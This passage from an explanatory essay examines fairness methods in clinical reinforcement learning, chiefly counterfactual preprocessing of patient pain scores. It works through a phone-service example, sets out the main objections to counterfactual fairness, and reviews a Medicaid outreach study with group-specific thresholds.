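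In the cancer study, the inputs understated Black participants' risk and the outcome was probably much more accurate, so using race helped. In the health-cost study, *a* and *b* were nearly equal because the claims and the costs reflected the same shortage of care. Adding race would have helped little there, but changing the outcome helped a lot. Zink and colleagues cite the health-cost study as a warning that race adjustment may not help when a model is trained to predict a biased outcome.

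The old calculator for vaginal births may be an example of the third possibility, in which the outcome has the larger gap. Whether a vaginal birth succeeds depends partly on when the staff decide to operate. If they operated sooner on Black and Hispanic women, the records would understate these women's chances, and a model that used race would learn the staff's habits. This is a conjecture about the calculator, but it is a reason to check what determines an outcome before using it to justify a race term.

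The algebra assumes that each gap is the same for everyone in the group and that there is enough data to estimate the correction. It doesn't cover inputs that are noisier for one group. Zink and colleagues warn that a race adjustment can also fail through overfitting, where a model learns chance patterns in its training data.

For a reinforcement learning policy, *a* is the gap in the state and *b* is the gap in the treatment's benefit, as measured by the logged rewards. In PowerED, both the pain scores and the reward came from patients' own answers, so we can't assume that *b* was smaller than *a*.

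## Removing the attribute's effect from the state: the method and the objections

*Counterfactual preprocessing* changes the state instead of giving the policy the sensitive attribute. Before training, it replaces each patient's score with the scores the patient would have reported as a member of each group. Wang and colleagues developed the method for reinforcement learning in 2025, and Zhang and colleagues published a version with weaker assumptions in 2026.

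In the phone service from the worked example, a patient with a need of 6 reports a score of 6 if they are in group A and 4 if they are in group B. After preprocessing, the patient's state is the pair (6, 4) in either case, so a policy that acts only on the pair can't respond to the patient's group. The service still has to record each patient's group, because a score of 4 becomes (4, 2) for a patient in A and (6, 4) for a patient in B.

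### One patient over two weeks

In the first week, the method of Wang and colleagues shifts the score by the difference in group means:

$$\hat s_1(z')=s_1-\bar s_1(z)+\bar s_1(z').$$

Here z is the patient's own group, z′ is the other group, and $\bar s_1$ is a group's average first score. In the phone service, the averages are 5.5 in group A and 3.5 in group B. A patient in group B who reports a 4 would therefore have reported 4 − 3.5 + 5.5 = 6 in group A.

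From the second week on, a score also depends on last week's score and call. The method therefore needs a *transition model* μ, a regression that predicts the next score from the group, the current score s and the action a. Suppose the log leads to these predictions, where a is 1 for a counsellor and 0 for a recording:

$$\mu_A=1+0.8\,s-a,\qquad \mu_B=0.6+0.8\,s-a.$$

The two equations describe the same course of pain, except that B patients always report two points less. Suppose the B patient who reported a 4 gets a recording and reports a 5 in the second week.

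1. The model for B predicted a score of 0.6 + 0.8 × 4 = 3.8.
2. The patient's score is 1.2 points higher than that. This *residual* stands for whatever made the patient's week worse than expected.
3. In A, the patient would have started from a 6, for which the model for A predicts 1 + 0.8 × 6 = 5.8.
4. Adding the same residual of 1.2 gives a counterfactual score of 7.

The patient's state in the second week is therefore (7, 5), and the calculation for the third week starts from these two numbers. In general,

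$$\hat s_t(z')=\mu\big(\hat s_{t-1}(z'),a_{t-1},z'\big)+\big[s_t-\mu(s_{t-1},a_{t-1},z)\big].$$

Once the policy is in use, the service has to repeat this calculation before every decision, so it must store each patient's list from the week before.

Wang and colleagues built on FLAP, a method for one-off decisions that uses only the shift in the first formula. Repeating that shift every week fails because it doesn't account for each patient's history. Suppose a counsellor's call lowers the next score by one point in A but by two points in B, and half of each group gets a call. In the second week, the right correction for a B patient is two points without a call and three points with one. The group means differ by 2.5 points, so the single-step correction is off by half a point for every B patient.

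The two single-step methods that Zhang and colleagues tried had a switch rate of 0.20 for ethnicity on the PowerED data, slightly above the blind policy's 0.17. The same methods did much better in the simulated study of interns, so the damage from ignoring the order of events varies.

### States for fairness, rewards for value

The method also estimates the reward that each patient would have produced in each group and averages these estimates, weighted by each group's share of the population. The policy then trains on the lists of scores and the averaged rewards.

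Only the first half of this is necessary for fairness. A trained policy chooses a call based on the patient's list, so the call is the same across groups if the list is. This would be true even if the training rewards were nonsense. Processing the rewards helps the policy choose *good* calls for each list.

To see the difference, take the version of the phone service in which everyone reports accurately and B's need really is two points lower. Patients with the list (6, 4) are then A patients with a need of 6, for whom a call is worth 0.5 points, and B patients with a need of 4, for whom it is worth −1.5. Group A makes up 80% of the patients, so phoning everyone with this list earns an average of

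$$0.8\times0.5+0.2\times(-1.5)=0.1.$$

Suppose instead that staff had phoned 20% of A patients and 80% of B patients, rather than tossing a coin. Each group would then have received half of the logged calls to patients with this list, and the average reward for those calls would be −0.5. A policy trained on the original rewards would phone no one with the list (6, 4). That is just as fair as phoning them all, but it earns less. The averaged reward is 0.1 no matter whom the staff phoned.

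### What the residual has to mean

In the two-week example, the residual of 1.2 points moved from B to A unchanged. This is correct only if background factors add the same number of points to the score in both groups. Wang and colleagues make this *additivity* assumption and acknowledge that it can be restrictive.

The method fails, for example, if B patients report half their need instead of two points less. Their scores then run from 0.5 to 5 and average 2.75, so the method adds 2.75 points to each. A patient with a need of 10 reports a 5 and gets a counterfactual score of 7.75, which is too low, while a patient with a need of 2 reports a 1 and gets 3.75, which is too high.

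Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by matching ranks instead of adding points. They assume that, for a given group, last score and last call, a patient's score depends on a single hidden factor and always rises with it. A patient would then have the same rank among comparable patients in either group. If a patient's score is at the 75th percentile for B patients with the same history, the counterfactual score is the 75th percentile for A patients with the counterfactual history. When B patients report half their need, this method correctly maps the highest score in B, a 5, to the highest in A, a 10. Zhang and colleagues prove that additivity is a special case of their assumption.

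If the hidden factor is a patient's actual pain, as they suggest, the assumption means more pain always leads to a higher score in each group. This seems reasonable, but on a whole-number scale a small increase in pain often leaves the score unchanged.

But reading the hidden factor as pain also adds a much stronger assumption, because the hidden factors in both models are independent of the sensitive attribute. If the hidden factor is actual pain, patients with the same recorded history must be in equal pain on average in both groups, and any remaining difference in scores must come from how they report it. The scores in the worked example could not show whether this is true.

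The way patients enter a study can also make the assumption false, for instance if Hispanic patients waited until they were in more pain before going to an emergency department. *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* (2022) discusses such problems, which arise even if one accepts causal models of race.

An experiment could not fully test these models either, as Silva (2024) explains in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*. Silva, who helped write the original definition of counterfactual fairness, considers the score a person would have in each of two groups and the correlation ρ between those scores. Nobody ever observes both scores for the same person, so ρ cannot be determined from data.

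Suppose scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, and let ρ be the correlation between a person's score in one group and the score the same person would have in the other. If ρ is 1, a person who scores 2 in one group would also score 2 in the other. If ρ is 0.5, that person would score 1 on average in the other group, with a standard deviation of 0.87. Each group's distribution of scores is the same in either case. Matching ranks amounts to assuming that ρ is 1.

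Silva recommends that researchers calculate the range of counterfactual answers that fit the data, rather than give up counterfactuals. Kusner and colleagues also point to a method that makes decisions approximately fair under several competing causal models at once.

### One correction for two different causes

When B patients under-report their need by two points and the rewards are accurate, preprocessing restores the calls they lost. In either group, a patient with a need of 6 has the list (6, 4), and a call is worth 0.5. The policy phones everyone with a need of 6 or more, which is half of each group.

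When B's need really is two points lower, the policy makes the same calls. The table shows how much a call benefits the patients with each list.

| Scores in A and B | Worth to A patients | Worth to B patients | Averaged reward | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 3) | −0.5 | −2.5 | −0.9 | Recording |
| (6, 4) | 0.5 | −1.5 | 0.1 | Counsellor |
| (7, 5) | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.1 | Counsellor |
| (8, 6) | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.1 | Counsellor |

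Group B patients with needs of 4 and 5 now get calls that benefit them less than the counsellor's time is worth. After subtracting the value of that time, group B's average benefit falls from 0.45 to 0.25 points per patient, and group A gains nothing.

If B patients under-report their need and the service also calculates the rewards from their reports, the log contains exactly the same scores and rewards as if B's need really were lower, so the method can't use the data to distinguish an error from a real difference. In that situation, preprocessing does better than giving the policy the patient's group, which left B's calls at 30% in the worked example. Preprocessing restores them to 50% because it removes the whole difference between the groups, without needing a reward that shows the difference is an error. It therefore also removes real differences.

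Someone therefore has to decide which effects of the attribute are unfair, for reasons that don't come from the log. Silva makes this point about counterfactual fairness in general and calls value judgements part of the input to a machine learning system. In the phone service, whoever decides first has to make a causal judgement about whether B patients under-report.

### When a fair policy leaves both groups worse off

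When the groups really differ in need and have equal numbers of patients, the averaged reward for the list (6, 4) is −0.5, so the policy doesn't phone these patients. It phones A patients from a need of 7 and B patients from a need of 5, so A patients with a need of 6 miss a worthwhile call and B patients with a need of 5 get one that isn't worthwhile. Compared with phoning everyone whose need is 6 or more, the average benefit falls from 1.25 to 1.20 in A and from 0.45 to 0.40 in B.

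Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, prove that such losses are typical of causal fairness rules. In their main example, a college has limited places, and its decision-makers all want more graduates but put different weights on diversity. For almost every possible population, any policy that satisfies counterfactual fairness has an alternative that all of these decision-makers would prefer. In a simulation with 100,000 applicants, the alternative produced more graduates and admitted more applicants from the disadvantaged group.

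The only counterfactually fair way to fill all the places in that simulation is a lottery. The applicant with the best chance of admission could have had any test score if they had belonged to the other group, because race affects schooling and schooling affects people differently. Counterfactual fairness requires the applicant's average chance over these possible scores to equal their actual chance. Nobody has a better chance, so the average can be that high only if every score in the other group brings the same chance. Everyone in the first group must have that chance too, by the same argument applied to an applicant from the other group.

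If the college also considers age, and race does not affect age, a counterfactually fair policy can distinguish between applicants by age but still not by test score.

The lottery argument does not apply to the preprocessed policies, because both preprocessing methods assign each patient exactly one score in the other group. Nilforoshan and colleagues describe such an exception, in which switching race always changes the test score by the same number of points. A college can then satisfy counterfactual fairness by setting cut-offs that many points apart. The cut-offs of 6 and 4 in the phone service are an example. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect such uniform effects to be rare. The preprocessing methods do not need a uniform effect, but they still need the correlation of 1, which Silva says nobody can verify.

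Nilforoshan and colleagues recommend that a college decide how much it values diversity, add this to the objective, and look for the policy with the best results. Wang and colleagues accept that fairness can lower the reward, and suggest combining their policy with one that uses the attribute, with weights that reflect how much each goal matters.

### Removing some effects and keeping others

Another reply to the objection is *path-specific fairness*, which allows the attribute to influence decisions along some causal paths but not others. In the college example, race affects educational opportunities, which affect both applicants' preparation and their test scores. A college might allow differences that come from preparation but not those that come from access to test coaching. It would then work out the score an applicant would have had with the other group's access to coaching but the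 applicant's own preparation, and check whether the decision changes.

The phone service could allow the path from group to score that runs through need and block the one that runs through reporting. Suppose one point of B's two-point gap comes from lower need and the other from under-reporting. A B patient with a need of 5 then reports a 4. In A, the same patient would have had a need of 6 and reported a 6, so full preprocessing corrects the score to 6 and the patient gets a call. The path-specific version corrects only the under-reporting, so the score becomes 5 and the patient gets the recording, which is appropriate for that level of need.

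If the gap comes entirely from need, the path-specific version changes nothing, so neither group loses. This solves the problem in the phone service, but it does not answer Nilforoshan and colleagues' objection in general, because their proof also covers path-specific fairness. In the simulated college, blocking only the path through test scores still leads to a lottery.

The path-specific version also requires more information than the full one. An analyst has to know how much of the two-point gap comes from need and how much from reporting, and can't work this out from the scores alone.

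### Switching ethnicity or sex in a model

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that the idea of switching someone's sex or race in a causal model is confused. An arrow from sex to career choice implies that the two are separate, so that a researcher could change either and leave the rest of the model alone. They compare this with a graph in which being Catholic causes people to attend Sunday mass. Mass is part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is. If all Catholics went to a temple on Saturdays instead, the word "Catholic" would no longer mean the same thing.

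Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's main example is a study of graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but the gap disappeared within departments. It arose because women applied more often to the competitive ones. A causal model separates the effect of sex on the choice of department from its effect on admission. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that society's view of mathematics as a male subject is part of what it means to be a man or a woman, so the two effects are not separate. If they are right, this is a bigger problem for path-specific fairness than for the full version, because path-specific fairness depends on separating such effects.

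*The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) tentatively suggests that only a theory that reduces race to biology could make sense of switching a person's race in a counterfactual.

In PowerED, being Hispanic might affect pain scores through language, family customs or doctors' responses to earlier complaints. If these things are part of being Hispanic, it isn't clear which of them a non-Hispanic version of the same patient would keep.

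Kusner and colleagues reply that researchers can study one aspect of race at a time. For example, an experimenter can put randomly chosen names on job applications to change the race that an employer perceives. Researchers would learn nothing about PowerED from that experiment, because the algorithm was not given patients' ethnicity. But they could randomly assign bilingual patients to answer in English one week and in Spanish the next. If the scores in English were lower, the service could correct for the language of the call. Switching the language is a well-defined change, but it would cover only one of the ways in which ethnicity may affect the scores.

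Without the causal interpretation, it is less clear what preprocessing achieves. In the phone service, it gives half of each group a call, which satisfies demographic parity. Silva rejects the view that counterfactual fairness and demographic parity are equivalent. In the simplest models, a counterfactually fair decision also satisfies demographic parity, but the converse holds only under strong causal assumptions. Someone who rejects those assumptions has little reason to prefer the preprocessed policy to one that simply equalises call rates.

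### Calls refused in earlier weeks

Counterfactual fairness holds a patient's past calls fixed, even if an unfair policy chose them. In the two-week example, the B patient reported a 4 and got a recording. Had the patient been in A, they would have reported a 6 and, with a cut-off of 6, talked to a counsellor. Talking to the counsellor would have lowered the next score from 7 to 6. But the method uses the recording for both versions of the patient, so the second week's list is (7, 5).

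This accounts for some of the harm from the missed call. The patient is worse off than if the counsellor had phoned, and the 7 in the list reflects that, which makes a call in the second week more likely. But the policy can't respond to a missed call that doesn't affect the score. For example, a patient who missed a counsellor's advice about overdoses might report the same pain as one who heard it. Patients who get better without help also receive nothing for the weeks when they needed it.

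Wang and colleagues defend their definition by arguing that nobody can undo past actions. A service that wants to make up for earlier refusals can do so separately, as the US transplant network did when it restored Black patients' lost waiting time.

### When the correction adds unfairness

Preprocessing can make decisions less fair if the attribute has little effect on the state. Suppose two groups report pain in the same way, but one has only ten patients. If scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, the average for these ten has a standard error of about 0.6, so it might be 0.6 points lower than the larger group's average by chance.

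The method would then correct a gap that doesn't exist. A patient who would report a 5 in either group gets the list (5, 4.4) if they are in the larger group and (5.6, 5) if they are in the smaller one. A policy that acts on these lists could phone the patient in one case but not the other. A blind policy would receive a 5 in both cases. PowerED is about this small, with at most ten Hispanic patients.

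Errors also carry over from week to week, because each list is computed from the one before. With the transition model from the two-week example, an error of 0.6 in the first week still contributes about 0.5 in the second, and errors in the transition model add to this. Both papers prove upper bounds on the remaining unfairness, and these bounds shrink as the estimates of the counterfactual states and the Q-function improve. The 2025 proof assumes a fixed limit on the error in the counterfactual states, whereas Zhang and colleagues allow for errors that accumulate.

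With enough data, the method can work well. In the PyCFRL library's synthetic example, which had 500 people over 10 steps, Zhang and colleagues found a switch rate of 0.042 after preprocessing, compared with 0.446 for the blind policy. They attribute the remaining 0.042 to estimation error, since the rate would be 0 if they knew the true equations. To limit overfitting, the library splits the training data into five parts and processes each part with a model trained on the other four.

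The choice between the two methods also depends on how much data there is. The 2025 method estimates only averages, while the 2026 method estimates a range of percentiles, usually separately for each state variable. This takes more computation, and extreme percentiles are hard to estimate for a small group. For such a group, the 2025 method may produce a smaller error even though its assumption is less realistic.

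### Measuring need better

Measuring need more accurately could address the reporting gap without removing real differences. The phone service could ask a clinician to examine a random sample of 50 patients from each group and compare the results with the patients' own scores. If individual reporting errors have a standard deviation of 1 point, the estimated gap between the groups would have a standard error of 0.2 points, which is small enough to distinguish a two-point gap from none.

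The service would then add two points to B's scores if the sample showed under-reporting, and leave them unchanged if it showed lower need. The same sample would separate the effects of need and reporting, which the path-specific version requires. But this works only if the clinicians' assessments are equally accurate for both groups. An X-ray grade, for instance, would not have met this condition for knee pain.

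### Separate cut-offs for each group

A service can also leave the scores alone and set a different cut-off for each group. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that, in their setting, for any policy that doesn't take this form, there is an alternative that every decision-maker would prefer. But the cut-offs are hard to choose. In the phone service, cut-offs of 6 for A patients and 4 for B patients are ideal if B patients under-report by two points. If B patients really do have lower need, these cut-offs lead to the same unnecessary calls as preprocessing does.

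*Feasibility-Guided Fair Adaptive Offline Reinforcement Learning for Medicaid Population Health Management* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2025) tested a method with group-specific thresholds on records from a programme for people on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. Each week, care teams in the programme decide whom to contact and whether to phone them, visit them or refer them to other services. The records included nine types of action, and the reward was negative after an adverse event, such as an emergency, and zero otherwise.

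The method, FG-FARL, first predicts the risk of an adverse event from a patient's current state. It counts a state as "safe" if this risk is below the threshold for the patient's group, and then learns to imitate the actions that staff took in safe states. Basu and colleagues set the thresholds in two ways:

- In *coverage* mode, each group's threshold is the 90th percentile of its own predicted risks, so about the same share of states counts as safe in every group.
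- In *harm* mode, each threshold is as high as possible while the rate of adverse events among the group's safe states stays within two percentage points of a common target.

Groups with fewer than 200 observations get the shared threshold instead, because their own would be too unreliable.

With these thresholds, results were similar across racial groups, as intended. In coverage mode, between 87.5% and 88.1% of states in each group counted as safe, and adverse events occurred in 1.1% to 1.2% of them. In harm mode, at least 99.6% of states in each group counted as safe, and adverse events occurred in 1.6% to 1.8% of them. The summary of results gives these ranges only for FG-FARL, so it doesn't show how unequal the groups would have been with a shared threshold.

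The thresholds made no measurable difference to the policy's estimated value. It was −0.166 for FG-FARL, for a version with one shared threshold, and for plain imitation of the staff. Basu and colleagues attribute this to rare adverse events and a deliberately simple evaluation. The learned policy also varied little between patients. In the version with thresholds by age, the largest coefficient they list is 0.004, so changing that feature by one standard deviation shifts the odds of an action by less than half a percent.

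Equal coverage in this study means that the policy learned from the same share of each group's states, whether or not those patients got a visit, so it does not imply equal access to care. The thresholds apply to the risk of harm, not to how much a patient would benefit from outreach. In coverage mode, the method leaves out the riskiest tenth or so of each group's states, which may include many of the patients who need a visit most.

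Basu and colleagues warn that their method can't correct bias in the data. If one group's emergencies are less likely to appear in the records, that group's predicted risks will be too low. Coverage mode would still count 90% of the group's states as safe, so the coverage figures would look as equal as before.
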